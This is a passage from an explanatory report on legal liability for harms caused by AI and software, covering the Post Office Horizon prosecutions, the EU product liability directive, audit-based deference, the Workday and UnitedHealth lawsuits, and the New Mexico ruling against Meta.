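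The rejected job applicant could not rely on this law because, according to its recitals, discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability under it. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with fault-based claims, including some about discrimination. The applicant could instead use EU employment law, which shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. A paired test on her own résumé would be strong evidence of such facts. In *Meister v Speech Design* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that a court could consider the employer's complete refusal to give information.

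A directive needs national legislation, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. If the claimant's country is late, she generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they can't invent a presumption that contradicts national law.

### The English presumption that computers work

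English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it was not, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. This favours the party relying on computer evidence. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required that party to show that the system was working properly, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*.

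The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, sometimes showed money as missing from a branch when it was not. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices in cases involving Horizon evidence. The Post Office itself brought many of the prosecutions. Seema Misra went to prison in 2010, while pregnant, for stealing about £74,000 that the system showed as missing. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

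To rebut the presumption, a defendant needed evidence of a fault, but the error records belonged to the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* adds that sub-postmasters lacked the computing and accounting skills to find faults themselves. The Post Office's conduct also contributed to the convictions. The Court of Appeal blamed it for failing to investigate and disclose problems it knew about, and a prosecutor who hides records of such problems can mislead a court under almost any rule.

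The presumption also encourages a mistake about probability. Suppose a computer system is right in 99.9 percent of branches each year, and there are 10,000 branches. It will wrongly report missing money in about 10 of them. If money is really stolen at 10 other branches, about half of the reported losses are false, even though the system is almost always right. A court therefore has to ask how likely a reported loss is to be false, rather than how often the system makes errors overall.

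Reform of the presumption has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill in the House of Lords that would have abolished the presumption. Courts could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it. They could have admitted other computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister, who seemed to prefer changing the Criminal Procedure Rules, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The bill became law on 8 May without the amendment, so the presumption remains.

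Ministers have argued that almost every criminal case uses computer evidence, so requiring proof of reliability would cause long delays. The amendment would largely avoid such delays, because most defendants have no reason to challenge the time on a text message. Lord Arbuthnot told the Lords that, according to the minister's own letter, France, Germany and India have stricter requirements. Rule changes for criminal cases may not extend to civil ones or give defendants the access they need to test a system.

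The presumption is an even worse fit for AI. A language model that produces a false statement may be working as designed, so evidence that the computer was working correctly does not show that its answer was true. An audit of the model's errors on similar questions would be much more useful, and a defendant could use it to rebut the presumption.

### Should courts trust an agency that has audited its AI?

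A presumption can also reward an organisation for commissioning an audit. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes such a presumption for US federal agencies, which have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". At present, judges who can't evaluate an agency's technical work tend to check its procedures and stated reasons instead. Caputo argues that this works badly for AI because an agency can write a plausible explanation for an output without knowing what produced it.

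Under "deference to audit", an agency would keep a file on each important system, with its purpose, data, error rates for different groups, stress tests and changes. If an independent body verified that the agency had met set standards, courts would presume that the technical part of the agency's decision was reasonable. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed, but not merely by asserting that AI is untrustworthy. They could use the agency's file to find such flaws.

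One objection is that a weak audit would then protect a faulty system. Suppose that 20 of 100 agency systems have a serious fault. A weak audit passes all 80 sound systems and 16 of the faulty ones, so 17 percent of the systems that pass are faulty, only slightly less than the 20 percent before the audit. A strong audit that passes all the sound systems but only two faulty ones reduces the figure to about 2 percent. Both audits produce a certificate, but a court has good reason to defer to the strong audit and almost none to defer to the weak one. The DNA laboratories whose tests omitted the hardest samples could arguably have met their standard too.

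Caputo acknowledges that judges can check whether an agency produced the documents but not whether they are accurate, and suggests combining internal auditors, government watchdogs and a central review of high-impact systems. That would help, but the watchdogs need staff and money, and a person who has lost a disability benefit is unlikely to have an expert who can find a flaw the watchdogs missed.

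The presumption would be safer if it covered only what the auditor had tested. An audit of last year's version should not protect this year's, and an audit of average accuracy should not protect against a claim that the system fails people with a rare disability. The agency should also lose the presumption if it refuses to let the challenger's expert examine the data, much as a company does under Article 10 of the EU Directive.

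A technical audit should not settle whether an agency's rule was lawful. Robodebt's debts would have been unlawful even if its software had passed a test of its arithmetic. Caputo would leave such legal questions to the courts, but an agency could still present a policy choice as a technical setting. If the agency accepts wrongly refusing 5 percent of eligible claimants to catch more fraud, an auditor can confirm that rate but not whether it is acceptable.

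## Which party is responsible when several built and used the system

Even after a court accepts that an AI system harmed someone, it has to decide which organisation is responsible. Usually several contributed, and each can blame another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discussed this problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software contained errors, its manufacturer had left out hardware safety locks that earlier models had, and operators had grown used to dismissing its frequent error messages. Nissenbaum held that several people can be responsible for the same harm, so the involvement of many people does not mean that nobody is to blame.

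AI systems often involve more organisations than the Therac-25 did. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot, 2026) points out that an AI-assisted decision can depend on models, data, software, business rules and the people who step in, and that different companies often control these parts.

### Changing one component at a time

Suppose four parties contributed to the invented résumé screener: a developer supplied a general language model, the vendor trained it further on past hiring decisions, an employer set the cutoff at 60, and a recruiter approves the rejections. An auditor with full access can change one component while keeping the rest the same. She takes 1,000 older applicants' résumés, copies each one with a later graduation date, and compares how many originals and copies pass. She then repeats the test twice, once with a version trained on data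 without the age pattern and once with a lower cutoff.

| Training data | Cutoff | Originals that pass | Copies that pass | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's | 60 | 18% | 30% | 12 points |
| Without age pattern | 60 | 28% | 30% | 2 points |
| Vendor's | 40 | 66% | 70% | 4 points |
| Without age pattern | 40 | 69% | 70% | 1 point |

Changing the training data removes 10 of the 12 points, and lowering the cutoff removes 8. The two reductions add up to more than 12 because the age penalty only changes the result for people near the cutoff, and in this example more people score near 60 than near 40. The auditor therefore can't divide the harm into a vendor's share and an employer's share, but she can say that either company could have prevented most of it.

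Each company's choice was also necessary for the rejection of the 58-year-old applicant, who scored 57 and would have scored 62 with a later date. She passes if the version without the age pattern gives her 61. She also passes with her original score if the employer lowers the cutoff to 55.

The remaining gap of 2 points may come from the developer's model. The auditor can check this by testing other vendors' products that use the same model. If they show a similar small penalty, the model is the likely source. The auditor can also compare the vendor's forty customers. If the penalty appears at all of them, it points to the vendor or the developer. If it appears only at an employer that had the program retrained on its own recruiters' decisions, it points to that employer.

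To test how much the scores affect the recruiter's decisions, the auditor can hide them on a random half of the applications. If she advances 20 of 100 low-scoring older applicants without seeing their scores and 2 of 100 when she sees them, the scores are making a large difference. If she advances 2 of 100 either way, her own judgement is enough to explain the rejections.

None of this establishes fault. An employer that didn't know about the age penalty was not obviously careless to choose 60, though its ignorance would not be a defence in a disparate impact case. If the vendor warned the employer in March and the employer kept the cutoff, the case that it was careless is much stronger. If the settings log shows that the vendor supplied 60 as the default and 38 of the 40 employers never changed it, the vendor can hardly argue that its customers chose the cutoff.

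### Workday as the employers' agent

Federal job discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither because it only sold software. In January 2024 the court dismissed Derek Mobley's first complaint because he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency, according to Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. Mobley then also argued that Workday was the employers' agent.

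Judge Rita Lin accepted this theory at an early stage in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024). The statutes on race, age and disability discrimination all define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Lin reasoned that employers can't escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated rejecting applicants to its tools, citing a rejection he received less than an hour after applying for a job at 12:55 a.m. Lin again rejected the employment agency theory. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools to discriminate.

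On this reasoning, a vendor's liability depends on what its customers let the program do. The résumé vendor looks like an agent of an employer that automatically rejects every applicant who scores below 60, but not of an employer whose recruiter ignores the scores. The seller of a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by a rule the employer typed in would presumably not be an agent either.

In May 2025, Lin let other applicants aged 40 or over join the nationwide age claim, treating Workday's system as a possible common cause of their rejections. Workday had objected that it does not recommend candidates, that employers use its features differently, and that applicants' qualifications vary. Lin replied that the group included only people whose prospective employers had used the AI features. The standard for this preliminary certification is low, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.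 If employers' own settings turn out to have produced most of any disparity, the case for one nationwide group becomes much weaker.

Two rulings in 2026 also favoured the plaintiffs. On March 6, Lin held that job applicants, as well as existing employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts have held the opposite, so a higher court may disagree with her. On June 22, Lin held that a vendor acting as an agent is directly liable for its own conduct under California's employment discrimination law (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). The plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove first that each of Workday's customers broke the law. Lin struck out a further theory, that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same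 tools to hire its own staff, but only because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. In these rulings, Lin assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true or asked only whether they were plausible. The plaintiffs still have to prove that employers delegated decisions to Workday, that its tools assessed the people in the group, and that the tools disadvantaged older applicants. Even then, Workday could defend itself under the age statute by showing that the disparity came from a reasonable factor other than age. The plaintiffs also lack most of the applicant data so far.

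Workday denies the allegations and told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. Even if so, the tools could still have a disparate impact. Mobley's résumé lists his graduation in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men, so a program could respond to his age, race and sex without having a field for any of them. Determining whether Workday's tools did so would require the missing data.

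### The defence that a person decided

An employer can rarely clear itself by arguing that a person made the decision, because it is generally responsible for its recruiters' decisions as well as its software's output. This defence is more useful to a vendor, and to any organisation that wants to keep its software out of the case.

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient needs after leaving hospital, in place of physicians to deny coverage. In *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of their seven claims because they would have required him to judge whether the denials, or the way UnitedHealth made them, were reasonable, and the federal Medicare Act displaces state law on that subject. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach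 of the related duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth's insurance documents stated that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions", so for these claims the court only had to determine whether that was true.

The patients therefore don't have to prove that nH Predict was inaccurate to show that UnitedHealth broke this promise. Their evidence of inaccuracy is weak so far. They allege that more than 90 percent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. Patients who appeal are not typical, so this figure doesn't measure the error rate across all denials, although Cen and colleagues describe a figure of about this size as an error rate. If 20 of 1,000 denied patients appeal and 18 win, 90 percent of appeals succeed, but nobody knows how many of the other 980 denials were wrong.

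In *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024), the Canadian visa case, the government's version of the defence succeeded. An officer had refused Fatemah Mehrara a permit to study management in Canada, and the file noted that the officer had used Chinook, which offers ready-made reasons for refusal. Mehrara argued that the tool had constrained the officer's judgement. Justice Battista called this speculative. He found that Chinook essentially organised information, and that nobody had flagged her file with the risk indicators Chinook can display.

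Mehrara won anyway. Battista found the refusal unreasonable because the officer had doubted the logic of her study plan without addressing her detailed explanation of it, and he sent the application to a different officer. The software was immaterial because he could decide the case by comparing the officer's reasons with Mehrara's evidence. The patients in *Lokken* can't win this way, because they claim that the program decided, not a physician. Someone trying to prove that Chinook made officers refuse more applicants would also need evidence about the tool. Battista recognised that such records could matter in other cases, and warned that the government's daily deletion of them "may not reflect best practice".

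### Records that show who really decided

In March 2026 the magistrate judge in *Lokken* ordered UnitedHealth to produce much of the evidence that could test its defence. The discovery order (2026) covers staff training and policies on care in nursing facilities, documents on whether the developers designed nH Predict to supplant physicians, and the records of the company's AI review board. It also covers evaluations, pay and discipline for the staff who recommend how much care patients get. The judge refused to order UnitedHealth to produce the source code, which she did not consider relevant to the contract claims. Many of the documents go back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth says it began using the program, so the patients can compare practices before and after. The judge cited a Senate investigation's finding that the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled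 after the change. The increase justifies further investigation, but UnitedHealth may have changed other policies in the same period.

Staff instructions may be the best evidence. InsuranceNewsNet, in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*, describes a report by the health news site STAT that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length the program projected, or about five hours for a projected stay of 20 days. This would leave staff almost no room for judgement if the goal applied to each patient, but they could lengthen some stays and shorten others if it applied to the average across all patients. The patients have until December 31, 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of a larger class, and the court's schedule (2026) has the case ready for trial in about December 2027.

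Override rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If a recruiter reverses only 10 of 1,000 recommended rejections, she may be approving the recommendations without thought, or they may be good. An auditor can find out by giving her 50 strong applications with falsely low scores. If she accepts 45 of them, she is exercising her own judgement, but if she accepts only three, her approval is little more than a formality. The auditor must make sure that no real applicant loses an interview because of the test.

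The time a reviewer spends on each case can also show that human review was a formality. A recruiter who confirms 600 rejections in two hours spends an average of 12 seconds on each, which is too short to read a résumé carefully. Mehrara's lawyers made a similar argument, but Battista gave their estimate of the officer's time no weight because it rested on untested assumptions. A log of when the officer opened and closed the file would have been better evidence. Mobley's rejection in the middle of the night also suggests automation, though a simple rule written by the employer could have produced it without any AI.

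### How the EU directive divides liability

When several companies share responsibility for a harm, the European Union's 2024 product liability directive lets the injured person claim against them and leaves them to settle their shares afterwards. This could help the family of the 17-year-old whose companion chatbot praised her for skipping meals.

If the chatbot company built its product on another developer's model, the family can claim against the chatbot company as the manufacturer under Article 8. They can also claim against the developer if its model was defective and made the chatbot defective. If either company is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU is also liable. Under Article 12, companies liable for the same damage are each liable for all of it, so if the damages are €80,000, the family can collect the full amount from the chatbot company. The chatbot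 company can then seek the developer's share under Article 14, but if the developer is bankrupt, the chatbot company bears the loss.

The model's developer can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the chatbot's design. In the family's audit, the chatbot praised skipping meals in 60 of 500 conversations. If the model does so in only one of 500 without the chatbot company's added instructions, the developer has strong evidence that those instructions were the cause. This test is expensive for a family but routine for a developer, so it makes sense that the developer has to prove it is exempt.

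A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. In general, the modification must change the product's purpose, type or performance in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and must create or increase a danger. A clinic that retrains a general companion chatbot to coach patients on dieting could well meet this test, though one that only chooses an ordinary setting probably would not. A clinic that met the test could still avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product its changes did not affect.

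It is harder to determine when a modification is outside the original manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control of changes that it authorises or consents to, so a company that reviewed and approved the clinic's project would probably remain liable. It is less clear whether merely selling a retraining tool counts as consent. The recitals say that making it technically possible to connect another product is not consent, but they don't address retraining directly.

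Under Article 13, a company can't reduce its liability by showing that an outsider, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm. The injured person's own fault can reduce it, so the chatbot company might argue that the girl lied about her age. Contracts can't limit what the companies owe her, but they can affect how the companies share the cost. For example, a manufacturer that uses a small firm's software as a component may agree not to seek repayment from that firm. The law does not apply to free, open-source software that its developers supply outside commercial activity. If the chatbot company had used such a model, it would be liable for the model's defects, but the volunteers who wrote the model would not.

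### When the deployer must explain and the vendor has the evidence

The organisation that owes a person an explanation is usually the one that used the system on her, but much of the evidence belongs to its suppliers. Jankov and Piernot point out that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, hidden prompt, retrieved documents, thresholds or later processing. An employer with such a log can't explain to a rejected applicant why she scored 57, or check whether the vendor's explanation is true.

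A contract can close much of this gap. It should require the vendor to record the missing details for each decision, keep old versions working, announce updates and rescore an application on request. It should also give both companies the right to retrieve the records and disclose them to a court, which would avoid a repeat of the stand-off over applicant data in *Mobley*.

But the applicant has no say in the contract, and neither company gains much from preserving evidence against itself. A small employer also has little power to negotiate with a large vendor. Logging requirements set by law are therefore more dependable, if they make companies keep the records long enough. Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, once those duties apply. A person injured by a defective product generally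 has three years to sue after she learns of the injury, the defect and who is liable. A company that keeps its logs for only the minimum period could delete them long before she sues.

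## New Mexico v. Meta, a trial that combined several kinds of evidence

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also concerned a harm that several companies had contributed to. In December 2023 the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, accused Meta of exposing children to sexual predators and damaging their mental health. The state's teenagers also use TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, and many have other reasons to be depressed. Judge Bryan Biedscheid nevertheless ruled against Meta on August 6, 2026, and gave his reasons in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

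### A jury trial and a trial before the judge

Biedscheid split the case into two trials. In February and March 2026, a jury considered whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading people about the risks of its platforms. In May, Biedscheid alone considered whether the platforms were a public nuisance, which New Mexico law defines as an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. He kept most of the evidence about statewide harm from the jury to avoid confusing the two claims, but he used evidence from both trials himself.

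The jury had to compare what Meta told people with what was true. It also had to count the violations. Biedscheid told the jurors to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if informed. They settled on 75,000 and chose the maximum penalty for each:

75,000 × $5,000 = $375,000,000

Some early reports gave 37,500 violations, which would produce only half that total. The court corrected the verdict form on March 26.

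By Meta's own count, Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024. The jury's figure of 75,000 is about 38 percent of that. It would be a smaller share of everyone who used Instagram as a teenager over several years. Nobody identified the 75,000, and juries don't explain how they calculate their figures.

The size of the penalty depends heavily on what is counted as a violation. *No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that in a separate New Mexico case about privacy, misinformation and hate speech on Facebook, another jury found 43,899,720 violations of the same Act. That jury can't have been counting people, because New Mexico has only about two million residents. At $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been about $219 billion, but the judge reduced it to $25 billion in October.

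### Which fact each kind of evidence proved

Torrez's office started with a test account, a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl. Torrez said sexualised content and solicitations from predators quickly flooded it, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). Like any test account, the profile couldn't show how often real children had the same experience. Biedscheid's 68-page judgment doesn't mention the profile. By then the state had better evidence, from Meta's files, of what the recommendation system did.

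In June 2019, Meta tested what Instagram recommended to people who followed children's accounts and found that it recommended similar accounts and photos of teenagers. The document describing the test also reported that teenagers made up 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them. Meta could examine what its system recommended to suspected abusers, while an outsider can only imitate one.

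The judgment gives no figure for ordinary adults to compare with the 26 percent. If teenagers were 5 percent of the people Instagram recommended to ordinary adults, the algorithm was steering groomers towards children. If they were 25 percent, it was recommending teenagers to adults in general at nearly the same rate, which would also be alarming. In either case, Meta knew in 2019 that it was recommending teenagers to suspected abusers.

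In an internal chat from October 2020, an employee wrote that the People You May Know feature was responsible for 80 percent of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. The judgment doesn't explain how the employee got the number, but the message is good evidence that people inside the company knew of the danger.

Arturo Bejar helped the court understand how the system could do this. He ran a safety engineering team at Meta until 2015 and returned as a consultant from 2019 to 2021. He testified that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, including adults whose interest is little girls. The algorithm can do this without a malfunction or any intent to harm, because it predicts what people will engage with. Bejar had left Meta by the time of the trial, so his account is less useful for later versions of the system.

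Other documents concerned what Meta knew about compulsive use. An internal report from 2018 described features such as autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like". A presentation from May 2020, which drew on nearly 80 of Meta's own studies, explained that teenagers were vulnerable because their judgement was still developing. One of its graphics linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. In August 2022 staff reported that 18.3 percent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviours associated with problematic use. These records were especially important because the state's nuisance statute applies only to someone who acts "knowingly".

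The state used separate evidence, from health surveys and death records, to establish that children in New Mexico were unwell. Persistent sadness or hopelessness among high school students was 16 percent more common in 2023 than in 2013. The rate of major depressive episodes more than doubled over about the same period, and the adolescent suicide rate was 31 percent higher in 2019–2023 than in 2009–2013. These trends can't identify a cause, because much else happened in those years, including a pandemic.

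Clinicians, teachers and police officers described how the harm reached public institutions, which the state needed to show because a nuisance has to affect the public. Kimothi Cain, a child psychiatrist at the University of New Mexico, testified that children in crisis were sleeping in emergency room hallways while they waited for psychiatric beds, a problem that a survey would not have revealed. Her clinic's screening found that social media played a significant role in the conditions of about 30 percent of its young patients. The clinic's patients aren't typical of teenagers, and the figure depends on how patients and staff explain an illness.

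The commander of the state's unit for internet crimes against children testified that officers needed a warrant to open about 75 percent of Meta's reports of suspected abuse, because no one at Meta had looked at them first. He called most of the reports "junk tips". His testimony was evidence that Meta had shifted a burden onto the state, and it didn't depend on any theory about adolescent psychology.

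Each type of evidence filled a gap left by another. The surveys showed illness but not what Meta had done. The internal tests showed what Instagram recommended but didn't identify any victims in New Mexico. Without the documents, Meta could have argued that nobody foresaw the danger. The police and hospital witnesses made it harder to argue that any injuries were private matters between the company and particular families.

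### A cause among many causes

Both sides accepted that genes, family, poverty and violence affect mental health. Biedscheid found that New Mexico's children face more of these risks than many others. The state therefore had to estimate how much of the children's mental illness would disappear without social media.

Zachary Ward, an expert in health science and decision modelling, made the estimate from the 2023 state survey and published studies, adjusting for other risk factors that the survey recorded. He concluded that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21 percent of those with at least one concern. By these figures, nearly half of all children that age had some concern (0.10 / 0.21 ≈ 48 percent), so the definition of a concern must be broad.

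His estimates of the share of particular problems due to social media ranged from 15 percent for sleeping less than eight hours to 40 percent for disordered eating among middle school students. His estimate for symptoms of depression was 26 percent.

A simpler comparison from the same survey puts that last figure in perspective. High school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36 percent more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. Suppose that half of all students used it that often and that the link was entirely causal. Bringing their rate down to that of the other students would then prevent:

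(0.5 × 0.36) / (1 + 0.5 × 0.36) ≈ 15%

of the cases. Ward's higher figure presumably reflects a different baseline, in which teenagers use little or no social media, as well as evidence from other studies. The answer depends on what "without social media" means, as it did in the chatbot trials.

Even if Ward's figures are right, the chance that social media caused a randomly chosen child's concern is only about one in five, so a child who sued on that evidence alone would probably lose. The state didn't have to prove specific causation for any child because it was suing over harm to the public, and a fifth of a very large group is still many children.

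Meta's experts Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. A fourth expert, Justin McCrary, criticised Ward's analysis. Biedscheid considered McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete. He found the other three too restrictive and preferred experts who had weighed all the evidence together. He also noted that none of the three regularly treats patients. That is a weak reason to discount them, because treating patients doesn't qualify anyone to judge whether a study has isolated a cause.

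The legal test was much easier to satisfy than the one Meta's experts applied. Biedscheid drew on New Mexico's standard jury instruction, under which a cause can combine with others to produce a harm, as long as it is reasonably connected to the harm "as a significant link". He also cited the rule that a defendant must take an injured person as he finds her, so Meta was still responsible for making matters worse if poverty or abuse had already made New Mexico's teenagers vulnerable.

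The judgment doesn't report a margin of error for Ward's percentages. Depression may also lead teenagers to use social media more, the same problem as in the surveys of chatbot users. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who testified for the state, partly addressed this problem. She said that most studies following adolescents over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people who cut back in experiments become less lonely and depressed. Even if she is right, the effect may be smaller than Ward estimated.

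A judge has to decide the case even if scientists leave such a question open. New Mexico courts can order a company to change its conduct only if harm is a "highly probable" result of it. Biedscheid wrote that, even without Ward's percentages, it was very probable that features which measure popularity and encourage use at all hours would increase anxiety, depression and sleep loss. This reasoning is most convincing for sleep, since a notification at 2 a.m. can wake a child directly, and for exploitation when the platform itself introduces the adult to the child. The link between scrolling and depression is less direct and leaves more room for other causes.

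The reasoning is weakest where it moves from social media in general to Meta in particular. Ward's percentages covered all platforms. In a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, 73 percent of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57 percent used TikTok, compared with 50 percent for Instagram and 20 percent for Facebook. The state's own representative testified that criminals mainly use Snapchat for sextortion, in which they threaten to publish a victim's intimate images. Biedscheid replied that how teenagers use a platform matters more than how much, and relied on school officials who said that Instagram caused them the most trouble. These officials know what disrupts their schools, but their impressions allow only a rough comparison between companies. However, Twenge and a state epidemiologist, Dylan Pell, testified that Meta's platforms specifically were a substantial or significant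 factor.

Biedscheid could hold Meta liable without finding that it was the worst offender. He followed *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a California court held makers of lead paint liable for a nuisance to which other companies had also contributed. Meta's share of the nuisance affected only how much it had to pay.

### Safety work, Section 230 and free speech

Meta's lawyers argued that the company discloses risks and tries to remove harmful material, but admitted that some gets through, according to WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026). Biedscheid agreed that Meta had made significant improvements for teenagers, but noted that it made them during the lawsuit. He ordered the company to keep them.

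He found the disclosures inadequate. Meta publishes regular reports on how much content breaks its rules, but users had to go through several menus in the app to reach them. According to the state's expert Nathaniel Lubin, the reports also measure what Meta detects rather than what users experience. If a platform's filters miss most solicitations of children, its figures can look reassuring because the missed solicitations aren't counted.

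Meta's main legal defence was Section 230, which bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. The same law defeated the six platform claims in Stewart's collection. New Mexico planned for this defence by suing over Meta's design choices and Meta's own statements rather than users' posts, as the New Mexico Department of Justice explains in *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

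Biedscheid asked whether the duty Meta had allegedly broken came from its role as a publisher. No binding New Mexico decision answered the question for a case like this, so he relied on three decisions from elsewhere. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let a claim proceed over a Snapchat speed filter that allegedly encouraged dangerous behaviour. The Nevada Supreme Court did the same in 2025 for a claim that TikTok had designed addictive features. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court considered the death of a ten-year-old girl who had imitated a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm showed her. It held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it.

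The argument is strong for notifications and like counts, which Meta creates itself. It is harder to apply to ranking, because a feed of posts about extreme dieting harms a teenager partly through what the posts contain. The reasoning in *Anderson* also creates a problem for the state. If a recommendation is the company's own expression, Section 230 may not apply, but the company can claim that the First Amendment protects the recommendation.

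Biedscheid's remedies reflect this problem. He held that Section 230 did not block the nuisance claim, but refused to order changes to ranking, autoplay or infinite scrolling, partly because such orders could violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta could argue on appeal that it shouldn't be held liable for features a court can't order it to change. The state can answer that paying for treatment doesn't require Meta to alter anyone's speech. Meta has already warned that the verdicts against it erode free speech, according to Fox Business' *Meta vows appeal of 'landmark' social media verdicts*.

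### The relief, feature by feature

Meta had compared its platforms to a polluting factory to argue that a court may order the owner to stop the emissions but not to close the factory. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, treating posts and advertisements as the factory's products, which he would leave alone, and harm to children as its pollution. He also worried that strict limits on Meta alone would drive teenagers to its competitors.

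| Feature | Main evidence | Order for New Mexico users |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending people | Meta's 2019 test and the 2020 chat | Never recommend a minor's account to an adult who isn't already connected to it |
| Ranking posts | Expert testimony and internal research on engagement | No change to the algorithm |
| AI chatbots | Expert testimony on sexualised conversations | Prevent romantic or sexualised chats with minors, and such chats about minors with adults |
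| Autoplay and infinite scrolling | The 2018 report and addiction experts | No change |
| Notifications | The 2020 presentation | Generally none to minors overnight or during school hours |
| Counts of likes | The 2020 presentation and a federal health advisory | Hidden from minors unless a parent agrees |

The findings on sexual exploitation rest mainly on recommendation algorithms. Biedscheid wrote that he was granting no relief on the design of Meta's algorithms, but a ban on recommending children to unconnected adults limits what an algorithm may do. He seems to distinguish between introducing people to each other and choosing which posts they see.

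AI chatbots played a small part in the trial. One expert, Brian Levine, described how adults and adolescents could draw Meta's chatbots into sexualised conversations, but the judgment contains no estimate of how many children in New Mexico had done so. Biedscheid based the ban mostly on foreseeability. He pointed out that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers evade its safety tools, yet claimed to be surprised that they misused its chatbots.

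The findings on mental health can't be attributed to a single feature, because Ward compared children's exposure to social media as a whole, which includes ranking, notifications and cruel messages from classmates. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on recommendation algorithms, testified that Meta could design its ranking to serve users' well-being or education instead of engagement, but nobody measured how many fewer teenagers would be depressed if it did.

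Meta must also limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day. That would affect only heavy users, such as the top 1 percent of New Mexico's teenagers on Facebook, who spent at least 290 minutes (nearly five hours) a day there. For the features he left unchanged, Biedscheid relied on regular information screens and an educational campaign about the risks.

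Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million is for treatment. With the jury's penalty, the total is $942 million. The state had asked for $3.7 billion in May (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*) and for $953 million by June (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG seeks nearly $1 billion payment from Meta*). Biedscheid cut the proposed plan from 15 years to five because the longer one would have treated harms that don't yet exist. He also reduced the amount to account for Meta's market share, but didn't state the share he used, so nobody can check the calculation.

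### Nobody independent will measure the results

The state asked for an independent child safety monitor, and Biedscheid refused. He reasoned that a factory monitor measures known pollutants against set limits, whereas the state's monitor would have chosen both what to measure and what limits to apply. Meta will instead report on its own compliance twice a year in public court filings. The state can appoint its own reviewers and return to court if Meta falls short, and Biedscheid may still appoint a monitor for a particular dispute.

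The order contains one numerical target for reducing harm. Meta must report the rate at which it detects new images of child sexual abuse, and improve that rate by at least 5 percent within five years. If Meta detects 60 percent of such images now, it is unclear whether it must reach 63 or 65 percent. Measuring the rate is a more serious problem, because it requires an estimate of how many images Meta missed. An independent examiner could search a random sample of uploads for missed images, subject to strict legal controls, but the order doesn't provide for one.

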